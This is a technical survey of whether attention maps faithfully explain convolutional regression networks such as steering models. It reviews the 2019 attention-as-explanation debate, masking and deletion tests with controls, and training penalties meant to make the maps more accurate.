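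Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) found in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* that a classifier can learn to rely on this kind of absence. Each input had nine segments, only one of which determined which of three categories was correct. The network scored every segment, averaged the segments with softmax weights and classified the average. In one experiment with simple two-dimensional data, it learned to score segments from categories 1 and 3 above the background and segments from category 2 below it. An average made up mostly of background therefore indicated category 2. The network classified every input correctly, but its highest weight fell on the deciding segment only about 67% of the time. A steering network could similarly learn to give obstacles high weights, and to drive straight when the weight is spread over empty road.

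The effect on other weights can be stronger if the query depends on the whole image. Suppose a road sign has almost no weight, but its presence changes the query so that the lane line's score rises by 1. The steering prediction goes from $b + 0.9$ to $b + 1.95$. The map shows a brighter lane line but doesn't show that the sign affected the prediction.

### The corner cell

A convolutional network can be deep enough for every position to depend on the whole image. Such a network could compute everything relevant to steering and store the result in the activation vector of the top-left corner cell. The attention step could then give that cell a weight of nearly 1. No features would bypass the attention step, and the other positions would add almost nothing to the output. But the attention map would show one bright spot on a patch of sky, and anyone who took it literally would wrongly conclude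 that the model steers by that part of the image.

That map would at least look suspicious. If the network stored the same result in the cell over the lane line, the map would look ideal, even if the result came mostly from the car ahead. The training loss would be the same for these networks, because it depends only on their predictions.

Information moves only a few cells per convolutional layer, which limits how far the network can copy it. In the driving network, a corner position depends on 31×31 pixels of the image, so it can't hold information about the whole scene. It could still hold information from 30 pixels away, which might be enough to confuse a lane line with a kerb.

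Something close to the corner cell case happens in large vision transformers, where self-attention can move information across the whole image in one layer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found patches in DINOv2 that had unusually long vectors and appeared as bright spots on attention maps. A classifier identified the image much more accurately from one of these vectors than from an ordinary patch vector. The paper proposes that large models recognise patches with redundant content, discard the local information and use the space to store information about the whole image. To fix this, it suggests adding registers, extra vectors that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere else to store such information.

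Registers made the maps cleaner, but Lappe and Giese found that they didn't make the maps of large models more faithful. The weights on patches and registers sum to one, and the two larger models put more of that weight on the registers. Lappe and Giese then made the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the structure of the full output almost perfectly. In the largest, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did. For one image, the map looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full output was −0.0092, so the two were practically unrelated.

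They attribute this to the models having more capacity than they need, so they can finish combining information before the last layer. The driving network has only about 250,000 parameters, which is mildly reassuring, but the threshold may not be the same for a different kind of network. Processing each patch separately, as Graziani and colleagues do, rules out the corner-cell problem.

### High weights without influence

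Even in a true bottleneck with separate patches, a position with a high weight can influence the prediction but doesn't have to. With a linear readout, the effect of removing a position also depends on how far its readout number is from the weighted average of the others. If ten patches of lane line share all the weight and have the same readout number, removing the one with the highest weight doesn't change the prediction.

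Pandey and colleagues also tested convolutional classifiers on mosaics of nine small photographs. One tile showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight came from seven other categories. The network scored each tile separately, so it couldn't have copied information from one tile to another. It named the object correctly in 95% of mosaics, but gave the highest weight to the correct tile in only 80%. So in at least 15% of mosaics, it named the object correctly while giving the highest weight to a wrong tile.

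One explanation is that a powerful classifier can learn to recognise the object in an evenly weighted average of all nine tiles, before the attention weights have learned to pick out the right tile. The predictions are then already accurate, so training does little to improve the attention weights. This explanation applies equally to regression.

Language models provide further examples. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Voita and colleagues removed individual attention heads. Heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads with lower average weights were essential for handling rare words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at a model told not to use a particular word. The model's average attention to that word in the instruction was nearly the same when it used the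 word anyway (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012).

### The 2019 dispute

Another objection to reading attention weights as explanations is that very different weights might have produced the same prediction. If so, it is hard to say that the model made the prediction because of the weights it had. The main experiments on this are from 2019 and used language models, mostly classifiers.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly used recurrent networks that process a text in both directions before the attention step. Their tasks included judging film reviews, identifying diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about news stories. They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across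 the classification datasets.

Next, they shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when a single word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were easy to find for many texts, but harder to find when the model detected diabetes, perhaps because a few words in the notes are decisive.

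This result comes partly from using classifiers. The last step of a classifier converts a raw score into a probability, so a fall in the score from −4.6 to −6 changes the output only from 0.010 to 0.002. A regression model has no such step, so a fall of 1.4 in the steering example changes the output by 1.4 degrees, which is also the median change when the three weights are shuffled. Shuffling the weights could therefore have a much more visible effect in a regression model.

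Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention step and rescaled the remaining weights. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten categories. In recurrent models with attention over sentences, only 8% to 12% of texts changed category when the top-weighted sentence was removed but not when a random sentence was. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the category. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence.

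They then removed items one at a time until the predicted category changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention step, ordering by the output's gradient with respect to each weight took fewer removals than ordering by weight at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better still. In a regression model with a linear readout, that product is the contribution $a_i c_i$, so this result supports drawing contributions rather than weights.

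Both papers also found that attention weights are more informative when each position represents mostly its own word. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the average τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Serrano and Smith tried convolutional layers that mixed each word with at most two neighbours on either side. With attention over words, the predicted category changed after far fewer removals than in recurrent models. Without mixing, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention weights should therefore be more informative in a convolutional regression model with small receptive fields than in recurrent models.

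### Why one number leaves the weights open

For a regression model with a linear readout, alternative weights follow from simple algebra. However many positions there are, the weights have to satisfy only two equations to give the same prediction:

$$\sum_i a_i = 1, \qquad \sum_i a_i c_i = \hat{y} - b$$

They must also not be negative. In the steering example, every set of weights of the form

$$(0.775 - 1.75t,\;\; 0.225 + 0.75t,\;\; t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.443$$

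gives $b + 0.9$. The original weights have $t = 0.1$. Setting $t$ to 0 gives (0.775, 0.225, 0), which ignores the kerb, and the largest possible $t$ gives (0, 0.557, 0.443), which ignores the road. With 200 positions, there are 198 independent ways to vary the weights without changing the prediction.

The range of possible weights narrows as the prediction approaches its limit. If the prediction were $b + 3.9$, just below the maximum of $b + 4$, the lane line's weight would have to be between 0.975 and 0.986. The diabetes cases may be similar, since the model can reach a confident diagnosis only by giving enough weight to the few words that support it.

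Attention weights that produce the same pooled vector give the same prediction, even if nonlinear layers follow the pooling. If the value vectors have 64 entries, keeping the pooled vector fixed imposes 64 equations on the 200 weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. This leaves at least 135 independent ways to vary the weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) gives the equivalent result for transformers, where infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output when the input is longer than the vectors in an attention head. One remedy is to subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, but the remaining numbers may no longer be shares that sum to one. The paper proposes a different projection to fix this.

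Different attention weights can produce the same pooled vector because pooling adds the positions together. Pham and Cangelosi's network keeps the positions separate, so changing a weight changes what the next layer receives, unless the activation vector at that position is zero. Later layers could still turn two different grids into the same output, because the final output is a small set of numbers.

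### Weights that the network has to compute

Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a trained model can't set its weights this way, because it computes them with parameters that were learned together with the other layers and have to work for every input.

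This is a severe restriction. Suppose the driving network has a fixed query of 64 numbers and nothing else changes. Finding another query that gives the same predictions for 1,000 images means solving 1,000 equations with 64 unknowns, which is generally impossible. So the 198 ways to vary the weights for each image are mostly unavailable.

Retraining the whole network gives the attention weights some freedom again, because the value vectors and the readout can change too. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models on four of Jain and Wallace's datasets to match the original predictions with different attention weights. The new weights differed from the originals by more than 0.4 on average, where the largest possible difference is 0.69. The predicted probabilities changed by an average of only 0.014 to 0.036, and the models were about as accurate as the originals. Properly trained models can therefore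 produce very different attention maps while making similar predictions, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that adjusting the weights separately for each text makes such maps seem considerably easier to obtain than they are.

They then tested whether the original weights contained more useful information than the alternatives. They fixed each set of weights inside a simpler network that processed every word separately, then trained the rest of that network. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

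| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly beat the alternatives on three of the four datasets, so they aren't arbitrary. However, this experiment shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task. The original network could have identified those words and still relied on something else, particularly since its recurrent layers had already mixed the words together.

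A simpler experiment may be more useful in practice. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the original kind of model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. An engineer could retrain her steering network with a plain average over positions. If the error hardly increases, the task doesn't require the network to choose between regions, and she has less reason to expect the attention map to be informative.

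The task can also limit which attention weights work well. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) analyses a problem in which the number to predict depends on only one item in a sequence, whose location varies. In the attention model, the key identifies the relevant item and the value supplies the regression coefficients. Weight on any other item would only add noise. Steering limits the weights less, because the lane line, the kerb and the car ahead may all carry overlapping evidence.

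Training the same model several times shows how much the weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. The weights were fairly stable for the short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes. Graziani and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason to average the attention weights of five models trained on different parts of their data. They say this averaging ensures a trustworthy interpretation.

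Averaging the attention weights over the five models reduces the influence of any one training run. But each model has its own readout numbers, so the averaged weights needn't reproduce any model's predictions. Averaging the contributions $a_i c_i$ would be better, because the averaged contributions add up to the average of the five predictions when the constant term is zero.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

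More recent papers mostly accept that attention weights can be informative, but disagree about how much checking the weights need. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one. To support its attention maps, it removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* goes further, arguing that examining weights can't establish what causes a model's output without intervening on the model. In tests on tissue slides, *CAR-MIL* found that removing patches in order of their weight gave irregular results for a standard attention model, which suggests that the weights may not reliably capture the evidence.

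None of these papers studies a convolutional regression model, but attention weights in such models probably need checking too. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) describes Jain and Wallace's claim as "refined rather than overturned", and shows how much faithfulness can vary for a single design. It used the same attention mechanism to detect two kinds of fake speech and compared the attention weights with the effects of interventions. The correlation was 0.62 (p = 0.03) for replayed recordings. For synthetic and converted speech it was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is not evidence that the weights were faithful. The attention maps were numerically stable in both cases, so checking their stability would not have revealed that one of them was unreliable.

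## Testing a map by masking the input

The most direct way to test an attention map is to cover a highlighted region of the image and see whether the prediction changes. This measures how much the network relies on that region. Kim and Canny ran this test on their steering network in 2017 and found that most of the regions it attended to had no effect on its predictions.

### The causal filter

Their encoder consists of the five convolutional layers of NVIDIA's network, which turn an 80×160 image into a 10×20×64 feature map. They first trained these layers with ordinary fully connected layers on top, then passed the feature map to an attention step linked to an LSTM. A small network scores each position using its activation vector and the LSTM's previous state, and a softmax turns the 200 scores into weights.

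The model then multiplies each activation vector by its weight and joins the 200 weighted vectors end to end into 12,800 numbers, instead of summing them as attention pooling would. The output layers use these numbers together with the LSTM's current state. Joining the vectors keeps the location of each feature. Kim and Canny say it was much more accurate than summing, although their results table has no summed version. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the next layer has separate parameters for every position and can make up for a small weight with large parameters.

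They used three datasets with more than 1.2 million frames in total, or about 16 hours of driving. The table shows the mean absolute error on test data, in degrees of steering angle. The attention column gives the range over three settings of a penalty meant to spread attention more widely. (As printed, the penalty term is the same whatever the weights are, so a square is probably missing from the formula.)

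| Dataset | Hours | Fully connected, no attention | LSTM, no attention | LSTM with attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma.ai | 7 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| Hyundai research centre (HCE) | 1 | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 8 | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Attention therefore cost almost nothing in accuracy. To find out which highlighted regions mattered, Kim and Canny applied what they call causal filtering:

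1. Enlarge the grid of weights by a factor of eight and blur it.
2. Sample 500 points at random, with more points where the map is brighter. Time is a third coordinate, so points from consecutive frames can belong together.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins tightly packed points and discards isolated ones.
4. Draw the convex hull of each cluster, which is the smallest outline without dents that contains all its points.
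5. Set every pixel inside the hull to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse the prediction gets.
6. Remove the cluster from the map if masking it has no effect.

Of the clusters, 62% were spurious on Comma.ai and 58% on HCE. Kim and Canny say this is because the attention step has to pass on anything that might matter, and later layers determine whether it does. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

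These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper gives no threshold for what counts as an effect and no comparison with random regions. If masking hulls of the same size in random places also made the prediction worse 38% of the time, the 38% of clusters that survived on Comma.ai would be no better than chance. The filter also masks one cluster at a time. If the network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, masking one may change little, and the filter would discard both.

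Later work on attention in driving often skipped this masking test. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, acknowledge that unfiltered attention regions may have no causal effect on the controller, but leave filtering to future work. Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, trained a steering network with the same kernel sizes and strides in a driving simulator. The network weights 48 overlapping boxes and adds up their features. Cultrera and colleagues present its attention maps as showing what guides the predictions, but they did not mask the input to check.

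Masking seems to have been needed because a map of the attention weights doesn't show which boxes determined them. A single layer computes all 48 weights from the features of all the boxes, so a box can influence the output through the other boxes' weights. When Cultrera and colleagues scored each box separately in another experiment, the success rate on routes with a turn fell from 97% to 47%, so the network evidently relied on scoring them jointly.

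### Zeroed weights and blacked-out pixels

The introduction to Kim and Canny's paper describes masking a cluster by setting its attention weights to zero, but the method section describes setting its pixels to zero. These two tests can give opposite results.

Setting weights to zero stops the activation vectors at those positions from reaching the later layers. It doesn't change the vectors at other positions, which may contain information about the same object because each depends on a patch up to 61 pixels wide. Blacking out pixels changes the vector at every position whose receptive field includes them. This changes the scores, which can change all 200 weights.

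In the three-position steering example, setting the weight on the empty road to zero leaves the prediction at $b + 0.9$, because that position's readout number is 0. Suppose the engineer instead blacks out the road's pixels, and the network responds as it would to an obstacle, so that the readout number becomes −8. Even if the weights don't change, the prediction falls by 4.8 degrees to $b - 3.9$. Masking the input therefore indicates a heavy reliance on the empty road, even though setting its weight to zero indicates none.

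The two tests can also disagree about a car whose outline affects the positions beside it. Setting the weights over the car to zero may do nothing, since the neighbouring positions still carry the information, but blacking out the car removes it everywhere. (In a recurrent network, the mask has to cover the car in earlier frames too, or the network may remember it.)

Zeroing weights is a good way to test whether later layers use the attention step's output. But someone who draws the weights over a photograph makes a claim about parts of the photograph, and only changing the pixels tests that claim.

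### Deletion and insertion curves for a predicted number

A deletion curve tests the map's whole ranking rather than a single region. It plots the model's output as the input is masked where the map is brightest, first the top 5%, then the top 10%, and so on. An insertion curve starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) credits both tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, who designed them for image classifiers. If the map is good, the score of the original category falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion. The area under each curve summarises it in one number.

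A predicted steering angle has no such preferred direction, because masking an important region could move it either way. There are three ways to measure the effect. Suppose the recorded angle is 2 degrees and the network predicts 3:

| Masked region | New prediction | Signed change | Absolute change | Change in absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane line | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kerb | 4.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
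| Shadow | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The signed change shows which way a region shifts the steering angle. It should be averaged separately for left and right bends, because changes in opposite directions can otherwise cancel and bring the average for an important region close to zero. The absolute change measures how much the output depends on the region. The change in error measures whether the region makes the prediction more accurate. Masking the lane line changed the output more than masking any other region, but the prediction went from 1 degree too high to 1 degree too low. The size of the error stayed the same, so a causal filter based on error would discard the lane line.

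This problem shrinks when the error is squared and averaged over many frames. If $e$ is the original error and $d$ is the change in the prediction, the squared error changes by

$$(e+d)^2 - e^2 = d^2 + 2ed$$

For the lane line, this is 4 − 4 = 0. Over a large test set, the second term averages to zero if the errors are uncorrelated with the changes, leaving the average of $d^2$. The second term doesn't average out in a filter that evaluates each cluster separately.

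In *BEExAI*, a benchmark for models of tabular data, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) use absolute changes for regression and rank inputs by the absolute size of their attribution. When they kept the signs while explaining predicted diamond prices, the curve moved sharply at the start, levelled off, then moved sharply again at the end, because the inputs with large negative effects came last. This problem does not arise with attention weights, because they have no sign.

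Error is a sensible measure when accuracy is the concern. *Mammo-AGE* is a model that estimates the age of a breast from mammograms. To make its maps, the developers covered the image with black squares of four sizes, from 32 to 256 pixels wide, recorded the change in mean absolute error for each square, and combined the results. Several sizes help because a small square may hide a calcification but not a large area of dense tissue.

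The absolute change in the output is a better measure of what the network uses, and it doesn't need a recorded answer. It does need frames where masking can change the output. If the car is driving straight and masked images also tend to produce a prediction near zero, every map will score badly. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that detect AI-generated photographs. One detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the maps did measurably better than a random one on it. On a more responsive detector, 12 of the 17 maps did.

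Curves from different networks also need adjusting before comparison. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) normalises the areas under the curves because its classifiers' outputs are calibrated differently. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* subtracts each model's starting probability. For steering networks, an engineer could divide the change by the standard deviation of each network's predictions.

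### When the mask itself changes the prediction

The steering network never saw a black polygon on the road during training, so if covering a region with one changes the output, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar shape. The result can also depend on the fill. When Kuturin and colleagues filled the deleted regions with the average colour instead of a blur, it reversed whether one family of maps did better or worse than random maps. They ran this check only on the unresponsive detector.

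Black, grey and blurred fills all have this weakness. Sithakoul and colleagues replace inputs with zero partly because this tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero, but in steering, zero is a command to drive straight. A fill that makes the network predict zero has a large effect on a sharp bend and none on a straight road, whichever region it covers.

One remedy is infilling, in which a second model fills the masked region with plausible content. The result looks like a real road, but the infill may restore the feature that the mask was meant to remove. If the mask covers part of a lane line, the second model will probably continue the line from either side, so the steering won't change and the lane line will look unimportant. The second model may also add a car that wasn't in the original image.

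Another approach is to remove the highlighted regions from all the training images as well, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. ROAR, a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, works this way. The retrained network has been trained on images with gaps, but it isn't the network that the engineer wanted to explain. If the kerb is enough to steer by, a network retrained without lane lines may do almost as well, even though the original relied on them. It could also learn to steer by the gaps, since a long diagonal gap shows where the lane line was.

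If random patches of the images are covered from the start of training, the network learns from masked images and doesn't need a second training run. However, this may also make it rely on more regions than it otherwise would. If the network is already trained, a practical option is to repeat the test with two or three different fills for the masked area and trust only results that hold for all of them.

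### What to compare the map with

If masking the brightest 10% of a map moves the steering by 3 degrees, that might be a lot or a little. Comparisons settle which:

| Control | What it means if the control does as well |
| --- | --- |
| Random regions of equal size | The map hasn't found anything special |
| A centre-weighted map | The map mostly reflects where roads usually appear |
| A gradient map | Attention adds nothing to a method that needs one backward pass |
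| A map from a network with random weights | Training contributed little to the map's success |

The random regions should also have the same shape as the attention mask, because masking scattered pixels damages an image very differently from masking a solid patch of the same area. It is best to move the mask itself to random places in the image.

The centre-weighted map matters because the road is nearly always in the same place in images from a camera behind a windshield. A stricter control for driving is the average attention map over all frames. In the study of AI-generated photographs, a blob in the centre overlapped with the edited regions about as well as the best of the real maps (0.462 against 0.466), without using the detector. But it failed the masking test on fully generated images, where deleting the centre had less effect than deleting random regions. The strongest control therefore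 varies, so it is safer to include both the centre and random controls.

The engineer can also compare the map with one made by occlusion. Occlusion has an advantage in this kind of test because it also works by covering parts of the image.

Randomising the network checks whether a map depends on what the network learned. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, calls a method unreliable if its map doesn't change when the model is randomised. Random kernels can respond to edges, so an untrained steering network might highlight lane markings because they have high contrast. An engineer can test for this by masking the trained network's input according to the untrained network's map, and seeing whether the steering changes as much as it does with the trained network's map.

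An attention map always fails the version of the randomisation check that randomises only the layers after the attention step. The network computes the attention weights before those layers, so the map for a single frame stays exactly the same. Contributions of the form $a_i c_i$ would change.

Finally, the whole comparison needs repeating on several networks trained with different random seeds, because maps that are stable under noise can still differ between seeds. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how many flight cycles a jet engine has left. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings barely changed the maps, and the rank correlation between the original and noisy versions was about 0.98. Between two networks that differed only in their seed, the correlation was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

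Frames from one drive are also not independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical at 20 frames a second. Any margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole drives. When Kuturin and colleagues resampled whole scenes instead of single images, their intervals widened by 5% to 64%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have applied such tests to attention in regression models, though mostly to models that aren't purely convolutional. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner that predicts a car's path over the next four seconds. The planner uses attention to read a grid of features that large pretrained models extract from three cameras' images. They replaced the features in the most attended cells with the same camera's average feature and measured how far the predicted path moved.

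*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) forecasts influenza from 36 weeks of case numbers and written reports. The two sources attend to each other, and the test masks three weeks at a time. *Multi-resolution perceiver-based residual attention for explainable fault diagnosis in power transmission systems* describes a classifier of power line faults, which is a useful comparison because it has two outputs, the type of fault and its location.

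| Test | Measure | Most attended | Random | Least attended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, 5% of cells | Shift of the path (metres) | 0.717 | 0.066 | 0.0009 |
| Influenza, numbers attend to reports | Rise in squared error | 1.44 | 0.17 | 0.0025 |
| Influenza, reports attend to numbers | Rise in squared error | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Fault type, 10% of time steps | Accuracy lost (points) | 6.78 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
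| Fault location, 10% of time steps | Accuracy lost (points) | 0.44 | 1.17 | 1.03 |

Arithmetic alone explains part of the gap in the driving result, which looks the most impressive. In a model with one attention step and a linear readout, replacing a position's value with an average one changes the prediction by the position's attention weight times the difference between the two values' readouts. Masking cells with almost no weight can therefore hardly change the prediction, so a larger effect from masking high-weight cells proves little. *CVTA* (2026), which predicts irregular time series, has the same problem. It masks variables by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest, then compares the effect of masking the three most attended variables with that of masking the least attended ones. Masking the top three raised the squared error by 0.042, and *CVTA* concludes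 that the weights are faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the cells along the route the human driver took. These cells made up 2.2% of the grid, and replacing them moved the predicted path by 0.414 metres. That is more than half the effect of replacing the top 5%, with less than half as many cells. A map that highlights the road ahead might therefore do about as well as attention. The test covered 12 scenes, and because it replaced features rather than pixels, it doesn't show which parts of the photographs mattered.

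The influenza forecasts have a similar weakness, as the paper points out. The most attended reports tend to be the most recent, which would probably be useful to any forecaster. The natural control would have been to mask the latest three weeks regardless of attention. A similar control would help with *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026), whose network combines convolutional and recurrent layers to predict engine life. In all five engines shown, the highest weights fall on the last five to ten of 30 time steps. This paper presents the weights as an explanation of each prediction, but a reader can learn little about any one engine from a map that is nearly the same for all of them.

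The power-line results show that an attention map can be informative about one output but not another. Masking the most attended time steps hurt the prediction of fault type much more than masking random ones, but it hurt the prediction of location less. A regression network that predicts both steering and speed would need a separate test for each output.

Nguyen and colleagues compared attention with two other maps by masking the 20% of the input that each map ranked highest. This moved the predicted engine life by 35.8 cycles for integrated gradients, 35.3 for occlusion and 12.6 for attention. They advise using raw attention weights only as a visualisation. That advice is sensible, but the comparison is unfair to attention because the attention map came from a transformer and the other two came from an LSTM. The attention map also gives every sensor the same weight at a given time, so it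 can't show which sensor matters. The study didn't include random masking as a control either, so 12.6 cycles might still be better than chance.

Kuturin and colleagues compared attention maps with random ones. On their responsive detector, a classifier built on a vision transformer, raw attention weights beat random maps for edited photographs but not for fully generated images. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, beat random maps for both.

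One of the more careful tests for convolutional regression evaluates Grad-CAM, not attention. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) explains a network that predicts gaze direction, and compares two ways of computing the map on 2,996 images and five training seeds. When the 10% of the image ranked highest by each map was deleted, one version moved the predicted gaze 44% further than the other, and the same version was ahead for every seed. The advantage lasted until half the image was deleted, but the order appeared to reverse beyond 80%, so a comparison at a single fraction could have favoured either version.

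Removing the attention step, unlike masking the input, tests whether attention helps the network predict. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) removed it from a network with convolutional and recurrent branches, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.861 to 0.766. Attention clearly helped that network predict, but a useful attention step can still produce a misleading map.

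Masking can also help explain why a model attends to a region that seems irrelevant. The driving model in *Discrete-WAM* (2026) put a lot of attention on the sky. When the upper part of the image was masked, the attention moved to lane markings, road edges and vehicles. When only the upper part was visible, the model still planned plausible but less accurate paths. The paper concludes that the sky positions served partly to absorb spare attention and partly to store information about the whole scene, much like the registers in vision transformers.

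## Training the attention to give more accurate maps

Most of the attention maps in these tests came from networks trained only to predict well, so nothing rewarded the weights for matching what the network relies on. Several groups have therefore added a constraint on the attention during training, such as a penalty on jagged maps or on weights that fall outside the important objects.

However, a network can sometimes satisfy such a constraint on the map without changing what it uses to make its prediction. Suppose a steering network gets 1.2 degrees of its prediction from a shadow, which has an attention weight of 0.3 and a readout number of 4. If a penalty pushes the weight down to 0.01, training can raise the readout number to 120 and keep the 1.2 degrees. The shadow then nearly disappears from the map but affects the steering as much as before.

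### A learnable temperature and a smoothness penalty

In the most relevant experiment for regression, Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026, *SPEAR*) predicted properties of a material from its X-ray diffraction pattern, a curve with peaks at angles that depend on the spacing of the atoms. Their encoder is a transformer over the points of this curve, not a convolutional network, but the next step, attention pooling before the regression output, also applies to convolutional models.

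They changed the attention in two ways. First, they divided the scores by a learnable number $\tau$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the weights and a high one spreads them out. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at 0.5. Second, they penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring points. For a single query, the full loss is

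$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(\hat{y}_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda_\tau\,(\log\tau - \log\tau_0)^2 + \lambda_s\sum_i |a_{i+1} - a_i|$$

The first term is the usual squared error. The second keeps the temperature near a chosen value $\tau_0$, and the third is the smoothness penalty, which the full method averages over heads, queries and examples.

The temperature term doesn't limit how sharp the attention can become, though it may change how training proceeds. Dividing every score by $\tau$ has the same effect as dividing the query by $\tau$, so an ordinary attention step can already learn any degree of sharpness. A network can therefore keep $\tau$ at $\tau_0$, which incurs no penalty, and still sharpen its attention by using longer queries. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) found that a learnable temperature in a decoder of brain signals gave no consistent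 gain in accuracy over equal weights.

A temperature that varies between inputs can also make maps harder to compare. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), which studies attention-based regression, lowers the temperature when the vectors within an input are similar. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1. A bright spot might therefore appear on the map because the positions were nearly alike.

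The smoothness penalty constrains the attention map but doesn't distinguish the right peak from the wrong one. Its sum is 0.2 whether the weight is shared equally by ten neighbouring points or by three separate blocks of ten. A single spike in the middle of the curve scores 2, and a completely flat map scores 0. The penalty therefore removes spikes and favours wide regions, but any preference for one peak over three must come from something else, presumably the prediction error. Raghavan and colleagues show maps with no penalties, balanced penalties and too much smoothing, which isn't enough to separate the effects of the two terms.

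### Three peaks with a known answer

Raghavan and colleagues first tried the method on 500 artificial spectra, each with three peaks of random height, position and width plus a little noise. They trained the same network to predict the height of the third peak, with and without the attention constraints, and compared each attention map with the output of SHAP, which estimates the Shapley value of every input.

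Without the constraints, attention put substantial weight on all three peaks, while the SHAP values for the same network fell almost entirely on the third. So the network had learned to use the right peak, but its attention map incorrectly highlighted the other two as well. With the constraints, both the attention and the SHAP values were concentrated on the third peak. The networks with and without the constraints were about equally accurate.

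This is a good test because the heights are independent of each other, so the first two peaks contain no information about the answer. It also shows how an attention map can mislead, since a researcher who had only the plain map would have concluded that the network was using two irrelevant peaks.

Validation error was lowest at intermediate penalty strengths. With too much smoothing, the attention spread beyond the relevant peak and the error rose.

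### Diffraction patterns from a real material

The real data came from a thin film of rare-earth zirconate whose composition varies from place to place, with one diffraction pattern for each location. In one task, the network predicted the angle of the second peak, labeled {200} after the planes of atoms that produce it. This peak isn't the tallest, so a map that only follows height would highlight the wrong one. In the other task, the network predicted thermal conductivity, which probably depends on several features of the pattern.

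| Number to predict | Plain attention | SHAP, plain network | Attention and SHAP, constrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height of third peak (artificial) | All three peaks | Third peak | Third peak |
| Angle of second peak | Most strong peaks | Most strong peaks | Second peak |
| Thermal conductivity | Most peaks | Several strong peaks | A few peaks, notably {220} |

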